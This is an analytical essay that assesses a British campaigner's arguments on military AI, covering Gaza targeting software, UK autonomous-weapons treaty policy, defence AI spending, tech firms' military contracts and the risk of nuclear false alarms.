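| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 140 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 430 |

The article also gives a figure of 1,200 targets a day for the first five days, but this is unreliable because it comes from an Israeli statement about 6,000 bombs, not 6,000 targets. Elsewhere in the article, Webber and Parkinson estimate 600 targets a day for the same period.

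They go too far, though, in saying that only Habsora made the 2023 rate possible. Israel created the system in 2019 and used AI for targeting in 2021, when the daily rate was lower than in 2012. More plausibly, Habsora kept the air force from running out of targets. In Just Security's *Unhuman Killings*, a former head of the Israeli military recalls that his forces once found 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that in 2021 the machine produced 100 a day. In just over two months of the 2023 war, Israel hit about 25,000 targets, over four times the number in any earlier Gaza war.

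The figure of 12,000 civilian deaths is probably too high for the first 35 days, which ended on 10 November. The BBC article that Parkinson lists as a source for his Gaza figures appeared on 20 December. According to Just Security, the total death toll, including fighters, passed 18,000 only in mid-December. Israel estimated that it was killing two civilians for every militant, which would put civilian deaths at about 12,000 then, a month later than on Parkinson's slide. Even if 86% of the dead were civilians, as Webber and Parkinson estimate, his figure would require about 14,000 total deaths by 10 November, more than three quarters of the mid-December toll. The number of civilian deaths was appalling on either date, but this figure is not reliable enough to quote for the first 35 days.

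A larger difficulty is that Israel changed both the number of strikes and how it chose them. Yagil Levy, an Israeli academic cited by Just Security, calculated that civilians made up 30–40% of the deaths in Israeli campaigns from 2012 to 2023 and more than 60% in the new war. More strikes of the same kind would have killed more civilians but left their share of the deaths about the same.

Looser rules would explain the rise. Israeli officials admitted anonymously to hitting targets they would once have thought not worth the risk to civilians. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that commanders could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant and more than 100 for a senior commander. American intelligence estimated that nearly half the munitions were unguided. Hamas's use of homes and hospitals as cover also put civilians at risk, though it had done this in earlier wars.

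Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the defence think tank RUSI, blames people. In an early RUSI commentary, *Israel's Targeting AI*, he doubted that Habsora was as autonomous as journalists had reported, and argued that Israeli officers knew roughly how many civilians each strike would kill. After reports that a second system, Lavender, identified individual militants, he took the software's role more seriously, concluding in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that Israel had used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than refine it. But he still blamed the failures "solely on human choices". Israel disputes the reporting on Lavender and describes its systems as tools for managing intelligence.

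The loose rules and the software probably each increased the harm done by the other. Officers following strict rules would have rejected many of the extra targets, and without the software, officers following loose rules might have run short of junior militants to bomb. +972 reported that checks took less than a minute, but Israel has not published how long its officers spent on each proposed target or how many they rejected, so outsiders cannot separate the two effects. Gaza is therefore good evidence that an AI targeting system does not protect civilians when commanders are willing to kill them, but weaker evidence for Parkinson's own explanation, that commanders trusted the system too much.

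An American strike on a school during the Iran war may fit that explanation better. Cole and Wilkinson report allegations that an algorithm used out-of-date data to identify the school as a target and that human reviewers missed the error.

None of this directly supports the ban Parkinson called for in 2018, because a treaty on autonomous weapons probably would not apply to Habsora, as Just Security points out.

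### Britain and the treaty

SGR complains that the British government says it opposes autonomous weapons but resists a treaty against them. In 2018 Parkinson called for Britain to support a ban, but the accusation that Britain "refuses to support a treaty" comes from Manthorpe Rizatepe (2021), in the journal Parkinson helps to edit.

Britain's definition of an autonomous weapon made this position possible. In 2013 a minister told Parliament that the Ministry of Defence had no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention. But Russell explained to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the ministry used "autonomous" only for machines that can accept "higher-level intent", and called a weapon that follows identifiable rules "automated". A drone that searches an area for soldiers and attacks any it finds is autonomous under the American definition,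 because it locates, selects and engages people without human intervention. Britain could class the same drone as automated, and the minister's statement would then not cover it. Russell said Britain was giving up only "weapons that may never exist". UNA-UK reported that an earlier Lords committee had called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments.

In 2022 the government adopted a policy that relies less on the definition and calls it unacceptable for a system to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* welcomed the admission that a limit is needed but criticised the lack of detail. The ministry still decides how much involvement is appropriate. It might accept an operator having a few seconds to approve a target, which the speakers at the Westminster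 meeting all agreed is not meaningful control.

The government resists a treaty mainly because it considers existing humanitarian law enough, since a weapon that cannot comply with it is already illegal. According to UNA-UK, the government has also argued that the CCW "remains the right forum" for work on these weapons, which is a reason not to negotiate a treaty elsewhere. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review added that Britain's competitors are unlikely to follow common ethical standards.

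Russell thought the government's position made little military sense, because if Britain will not use these weapons, it should want a treaty that stops its enemies from using them. That argument would be convincing if its enemies were likely to sign. A treaty without Russia would leave Russia free to use the weapons and might restrict Britain further, depending on the definition. Parkinson needs to answer this objection, and the comparison with chemical weapons does not answer it. When an MP asked in October 2026 how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI, the minister listed UN discussions, work with NATO and initiatives on responsible use, but did not mention a treaty (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

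Britain does support the talks at the CCW, which it has called the best chance of progress. From 2024 a group of government experts there drafted possible elements of an agreement. In September 2025, 42 states, including France and Germany, declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Article 36 reported in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that Britain did not join them. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states in support of the draft (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

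The talks reached a compromise in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The convention's 128 parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument, choosing that word after some countries objected to "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, Farge (2026) reported for Reuters in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding.

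The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a treaty. Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider a separate process, which is how governments agreed bans on landmines and cluster bombs. Britain joined both treaties, although the United States and Russia did not.

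## British defence plans, technology companies and nuclear risk

Britain's reluctance to accept a treaty on autonomous weapons fits with what its armed forces plan to buy. Parkinson (2021) sees the military's growing interest in robotic warfare as a possible reason for the government's position. He argues that these plans feed an arms race, which technology companies profit from and which could end in nuclear war.

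### From research plans to an arms race

In October 2020 the Ministry of Defence published a science strategy covering seven "technology families": advanced materials; AI and data science; autonomous systems and robotics; power and energy storage; sensors; advanced electronics and computing; and "effectors", which include cyber weapons and lasers. Parkinson concluded that the ministry intended to bring most areas of British science under its influence. The list is broad, but the ministry would not control research in a field such as batteries unless it funded much of that research.

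In November the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced an extra £24bn for the armed forces over four years, and in the Integrated Review of March 2021 the government repeated its promise of at least £6.6bn for military research. It planned a defence AI centre and £2bn of spending on the Future Combat Air System, a project for a new combat aircraft assisted by AI and drones. UNA-UK's *The UK's Integrated Review and the risk of AI weapons* (2021) quotes the official description of the system as a mix of "crewed, uncrewed and autonomous platforms including swarming drones". Parkinson cites the ministry's chief scientific adviser, who said the military had already tested an AI-controlled swarm in 2020.

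Parkinson calculated that much of the £24bn increase was for older plans. The Conservatives had promised about £7.5bn of it in their 2019 manifesto, and the equipment budget was still about £8.3bn short. At least two thirds of the increase would therefore go towards keeping existing programmes on track, the largest being submarines.

Parkinson infers from these plans that Britain is adding to arms races between the major powers, especially in nuclear and robotic technology. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Written evidence (NPT0017)*, which he and Webber sent to a House of Lords inquiry on nuclear weapons in January 2019, explains how such races start. When one state increases the threat it poses, its adversary feels less secure and builds more weapons or makes them easier to use, which leaves both in more danger. The same could happen with drones. If Britain tests a swarm, Russian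 planners can't be sure whether it is meant to defend Estonia or attack Russian bases, so they might build their own, which would give Britain a reason to build a bigger one.

This is plausible, but Parkinson gives no example of a rival responding to a British programme. Britain may also be too small to matter much on its own. Its military budget of about £60bn is around 3% of the world total, whereas the United States, China and Russia account for 51%, according to SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026). The argument is stronger for NATO as a whole, which by Parkinson's figures accounts for 55%.

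Supporters of the British plans think weakness is the greater danger, because a government that expects an easy victory is more likely to attack. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made this argument much more persuasive. In his foreword to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), the defence secretary called the invasion a "stark reminder" that British forces must be ready for conventional war. Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) argues that Britain urgently needs better technology to deter its adversaries, and points to China's growing production of advanced weapons.

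Around 2016, Parkinson and Webber described aggression against British territory as "extremely unlikely" in Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Labour Defence Review*. They may still be right, but Britain has also promised to defend its NATO allies, several of which border Russia. Six weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine began, Parkinson warned that it was strengthening the push for military technology, but he did not say what might have deterred Russia.

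The war doesn't prove that Britain needs to spend more on defence. Russia attacked a country outside NATO and has not invaded a member, which suggests that the alliance already deters it. Parkinson and Webber had noted that NATO's European members spent nearly four times as much as Russia in 2015. That comparison exaggerates their advantage, since soldiers and shells cost less in Russia, but it still makes it reasonable to ask what the extra money would buy.

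### Human security and non-offensive defence

Parkinson wants the government to base policy on human security, which prioritises people's safety, health and livelihoods. He adopts three freedoms from the United Nations: freedom from fear, want and indignity. Under this approach, the government would weigh threats such as pandemics and failed harvests alongside hostile armies when allocating public money. He contrasted the £47bn a year that Britain planned to spend on its armed forces between 2021 and 2025 with about £6bn a year for cutting carbon emissions.

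Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR) had asked for such a change before the Integrated Review. Its *Written Submission to Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy* (2020) listed arms races in AI, robotics and other new technologies among the seven most serious threats to security, alongside nuclear war and rapid climate change. SGR wanted the government to cut the most offensive weapons first, retrain arms workers for green industries and stop funding research that might speed up the development of autonomous weapons.

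Parkinson recommends non-offensive defence as a way to stop an invasion, which human security doesn't address. In July 2026 he described non-offensive defence as defending national territory without deploying weapons that threaten anyone else's. This would allow short-range air defences but rule out long-range strike aircraft. If it worked, it would prevent an arms race, because neighbours would have little to fear. He combines it with "common security", meaning diplomacy and arms control that take account of every side's safety.

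Ukraine's experience offers some encouragement to anyone who wants to rely on defence. Chatham House's *I wrote the UK defence review* (2025), by a co-author of the 2025 review, says that Ukraine had held the Russian invasion to about 20% of its territory and that Russia had yet to show it could break through. But Ukraine had also used drones and missiles against the Black Sea Fleet, bridges in Crimea and Russian oil installations, and it still lacked the offensive forces to take back its land. A country without long-range weapons could not strike an invader's distant fuel supplies and ships, and might never recover the territory it lost in the first weeks.

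Britain is an island that few armies could invade, so a force designed only to protect its territory could be small and cheap. But such a force would do little to help defend Estonia. In 2021 Parkinson grouped deployments on Poland's border with Russia together with those in the Middle East and off China, as parts of the same "Global Britain" policy. Yet troops in Poland with short-range air defences would protect an ally without threatening much of Russia. Chartist's *Put human security first* argues that a human security approach would contribute to collective defence against aggression while avoiding geopolitical military competition. Parkinson's alternative would be more convincing if he made the same argument.

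Non-offensive defence also conflicts with the ban on autonomous weapons that he and Simms proposed. A gun that finds and shoots down incoming drones without waiting for an operator does not threaten other countries' territory, but their ban would cover defensive weapons as well as offensive ones.

### The 2022 AI strategy and the 2025 defence review

Parkinson does not seem to have responded directly to the Defence AI Strategy, which was published on 15 June 2022, ten weeks after his article on militarised research. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Other documents*, a page of its submissions and statements, lists nothing on the strategy. His 2023 talk on military science and his 2024 talk on future war cover some of the same topics. Drone Wars UK, another campaign group, criticised the strategy more directly in *Fine words, Few assurances* (2022).

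The ministry addressed part of his case. Alongside the strategy, it published ethical principles for military AI, which a government advisory unit helped to develop, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). The accompanying policy requires systems to be reliable and understood by the people who use them. Ministers later said in the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* that accountability "can never be delegated to a machine". These commitments formally cover two parts of human control, understanding the systems and being accountable for the use of force. Whether a person actually makes the decision still depends on how the ministry interprets "context-appropriate human involvement".

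Parkinson's objection to arms races still applies. In *Defence AI Strategy Launch*, the procurement minister, Quin, presented the strategy as a way to "secure our military edge" and dramatically speed up the adoption of AI. Rivals can be expected to try to remove that edge. Parkinson's concern about civilian research also still applies. When a peer asked in July 2022 what controls would stop scientists' work from being misused, the minister's answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, began with the commitment to use AI safely, lawfully and ethically. That commitment covers how the British armed forces use AI, but not how British weapons are used by foreign buyers such as Saudi Arabia, whose use of them Parkinson had criticised.

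In the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, a Labour government went further in the same direction. It planned to spend £1bn on a "digital targeting web" by 2027 and £1.3bn on the combat air project, according to Global Campaign on Military Spending UK's *Strategic Defence Review*. The web would link sensors to weapons, so software could propose a vehicle spotted by a drone as a target for artillery many miles away. The ministry said this would let commanders make and carry out decisions faster, as Morning Star's *MoD's £1bn AI spend could make violence ‘more opaque, less accountable’* (2025) reported. The review also included £1bn for air and missile defence at home, which Parkinson could support on his own principles.

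Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, explains in *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* why the speed is dangerous. She imagines an AI system reporting a hostile tank near a border. With only minutes to check, commanders decide to fire, but the tank turns out to be a school bus, and the other side retaliates. Scholars call such rapid, accidental escalation a "flash war". Parkinson's account of arms races mainly concerns rivals building more weapons, and Schwarz adds that competing for speed can itself make war more likely.

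The armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, told MPs that Britain would always comply with humanitarian law, in an answer reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Autonomous weapons systems*. But the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and fewer precautions are feasible when attackers have seconds rather than minutes to act.

Parkinson has not published a detailed reply to the 2025 review either. Global Campaign on Military Spending UK made the complaint closest to his own in *SDR announcement is a ‘blank cheque for the arms industry’*, accusing the government of putting "global force projection" ahead of the roots of conflict. Parkinson has concentrated on cost. In his July 2026 slides, he estimated that military spending would rise to £73bn by 2029-30, after allowing for inflation. He also calculated that cuts to overseas aid since 2020 would exceed £13bn a year from 2027.

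### Technology companies and the armed forces

Parkinson discussed the companies behind AI in a 12-minute talk at SGR's online conference in October 2025. About 70 people took part (Scientists for Global Responsibility, 2025). In *Polluter and cyber elites*, Parkinson (2025) argued that the people who run fossil fuel and other polluting companies increasingly share interests with those who run AI, social media and cryptocurrency companies. He counted each group's political supporters as part of it.

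He named three interests that fossil fuel and technology companies share. Fossil fuel companies profit when people use more energy, and data centres need a lot of it. He cited an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres' electricity consumption would rise by 130% between 2024 and 2030. Both industries want less regulation, one of emissions and the other of online platforms, AI and data centres. Both also sell to armed forces, which depend on oil and, increasingly, on information technology.

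The only contract he named was Microsoft's deal to buy electricity from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The deal shows how much electricity Microsoft wants, but it is weak evidence of an alliance with fossil fuel companies, because nuclear plants compete with coal and gas. He mainly cited individuals to link the two industries politically. Rex Tillerson, formerly of ExxonMobil, and Chris Wright, formerly of the fracking company Liberty Energy, both served in Donald Trump's cabinets, while Elon Musk gave $119m to Trump's 2024 campaign. These examples show that both industries had influence with the same president, but not that they worked together.

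Simms (2026), in *Polluter and cyber elites*, went further than Parkinson, describing an "apocalyptic conspiracy of shared interests" driven by the need to sell advertising. Advertising explains little about military contracts, though it may explain much about social media.

Parkinson said that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were "embedded" in an Israeli genocide in Gaza. He attributed this to a UN report covered by Al Jazeera and did not name any contracts. Israel rejects the accusation of genocide. Citing an article by his colleague Philip Inglesant, he also said that technology companies had discarded earlier commitments to limit their military work.

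Google fits that description. In 2018, after its employees protested against Project Maven, the company promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, when two senior executives argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. Sinha (2026) reports in *Progress for Whom?*, an article in an Indian communist weekly, that in May 2026 the Pentagon agreed classified AI contracts with eight companies, including all three that Parkinson had named.

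Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was left out. It had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a court in California had ruled a parallel one unconstitutional retaliation, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

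Anthropic is therefore a limited exception to Parkinson's claim. In a statement quoted by Access Now, a digital rights group, the company said that today's AI is "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. It did not object to military work in general, and its two limits would still have allowed AI targeting systems.

The dispute also complicates Parkinson's explanation. He stresses how profitable military work is for technology companies, but here the pressure to remove limits came from the customer. If a government can punish a supplier for insisting on safeguards, companies' voluntary promises offer little protection, even when they are sincere.

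### How a false alarm could lead to nuclear war

In their 2018 report, Simms and Parkinson describe how computer errors or sabotage could start a nuclear war by accident. The United States and Russia keep hundreds of nuclear weapons ready for launch on warning, so that a president can fire them before an incoming attack lands. If sensors indicate a launch, officers must judge whether it is real, and the president then has minutes to decide. A faulty sensor, a software error or a human mistake could make a false alarm look convincing, and if the president fired in response, the other side would detect a real attack.

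The danger is much older than modern AI. Scientists for Global Responsibility (2019) cited research that found an average of one nuclear near miss every three years between 1962 and 2002. Dangerous errors were common, but people or other safeguards stopped all of them in time. Stopping such errors is harder when people have less time to doubt a warning.

Simms and Parkinson think AI adds to the risk mainly by improving malware, which an enemy could use to corrupt the information that leaders rely on. Militaries often isolate nuclear systems from the internet, but this doesn't fully protect them. In 2010 the Stuxnet virus damaged equipment at an isolated Iranian nuclear site, and Simms and Parkinson say the United States and Israel almost certainly created it. Malware can also arrive in a replacement part or during routine maintenance. They mention reports from 2018 that China had hidden tiny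 chips in hardware used by American companies, which Apple and Amazon, two of the companies named, firmly denied.

Stuxnet is a better example than they suggest, because it also showed the plant's operators normal readings while it damaged the machines. But faking a missile attack would be harder, because an attacker would have to deceive satellites and radars that work separately, and do it convincingly enough to fool experienced officers. Stuxnet proves that malware can cross an air gap, but not that it could fake an attack this way.

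Since 2018 attention has shifted to AI inside nuclear systems. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* reports that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to nuclear command systems to process information faster. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that these militaries are not using AI for nuclear decisions, and that authoritarian leaders in particular do not want to give up the power to make them. Both could be right, because a president can keep sole authority to launch while software selects which signals reach his advisers.

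AI could also make leaders fire sooner by threatening the weapons they would need to retaliate. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the artificial intelligence–nuclear nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists the ability to retaliate among the main areas of risk. If drones and AI could track submarines, a government that feared losing them might feel pressure to use them early in a crisis. The 2018 report leaves this out, although Parkinson and Webber had warned around 2016 that new detection methods might make Britain's missile submarines obsolete.

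### Britain's warheads and human control

Launch on warning is mainly an American and Russian problem. Britain keeps its missiles on submarines so that it can retaliate even after an attack. A prime minister therefore does not need to fire within minutes. Scientists for Global Responsibility argued in its 2019 evidence that hackers could threaten British systems, even though the government said the systems were isolated.

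Parkinson criticised the 2021 Integrated Review, in which the British government raised its ceiling on nuclear warheads to 260 instead of lowering it to 180 as planned. He overstated the change by calling it a 44% increase in the stockpile. The new ceiling was about 16% higher than the existing one of 225, and the actual number of warheads can be lower than the ceiling. He was right that the decision reversed three decades of reductions, and he noted that the UN Secretary-General's spokesperson had called it a breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

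He also objected that Britain had widened the conditions for using nuclear weapons to include threats from "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact" to chemical or biological weapons. The wording was more cautious than he suggested. Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it reserved the right to review that promise if such threats made it necessary. But the government did not define the technologies, and a large drone swarm or a cyberattack using AI might count. An AI arms race could therefore give Britain new reasons to threaten nuclear war.

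Britain has since expanded its nuclear plans, announcing in 2025 that the Royal Air Force would have a nuclear role using American aircraft and bombs. Webber, not Parkinson, wrote SGR's response.

Some governments have responded to fears about AI by saying that people will stay in charge. In 2022 Britain, the United States and France promised to keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision itself. Russia joined neither statement. The UN General Assembly voted 118 to nine for a resolution demanding human control of nuclear command, but six nuclear-armed states voted against it, according to Pearls and Irritations' *AI's inclination to 'go nuclear'*.

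These promises rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but Simms and Parkinson described a human president who makes the decision with bad information and too little time. The 2022 promise is more useful because it also covers the information, though an officer who has two minutes to check a warning may have to trust the software that produced it.

Ending launch on warning would deal with the problem more directly, and Webber and Parkinson recommended it to the Lords. In its 2020 submission, SGR went further and called for Britain to end its submarine patrols and put the warheads in storage. That would make an accidental launch almost impossible. But an enemy could then destroy the stored warheads in a surprise attack, and reloading them onto submarines during a crisis might look like preparation for war.
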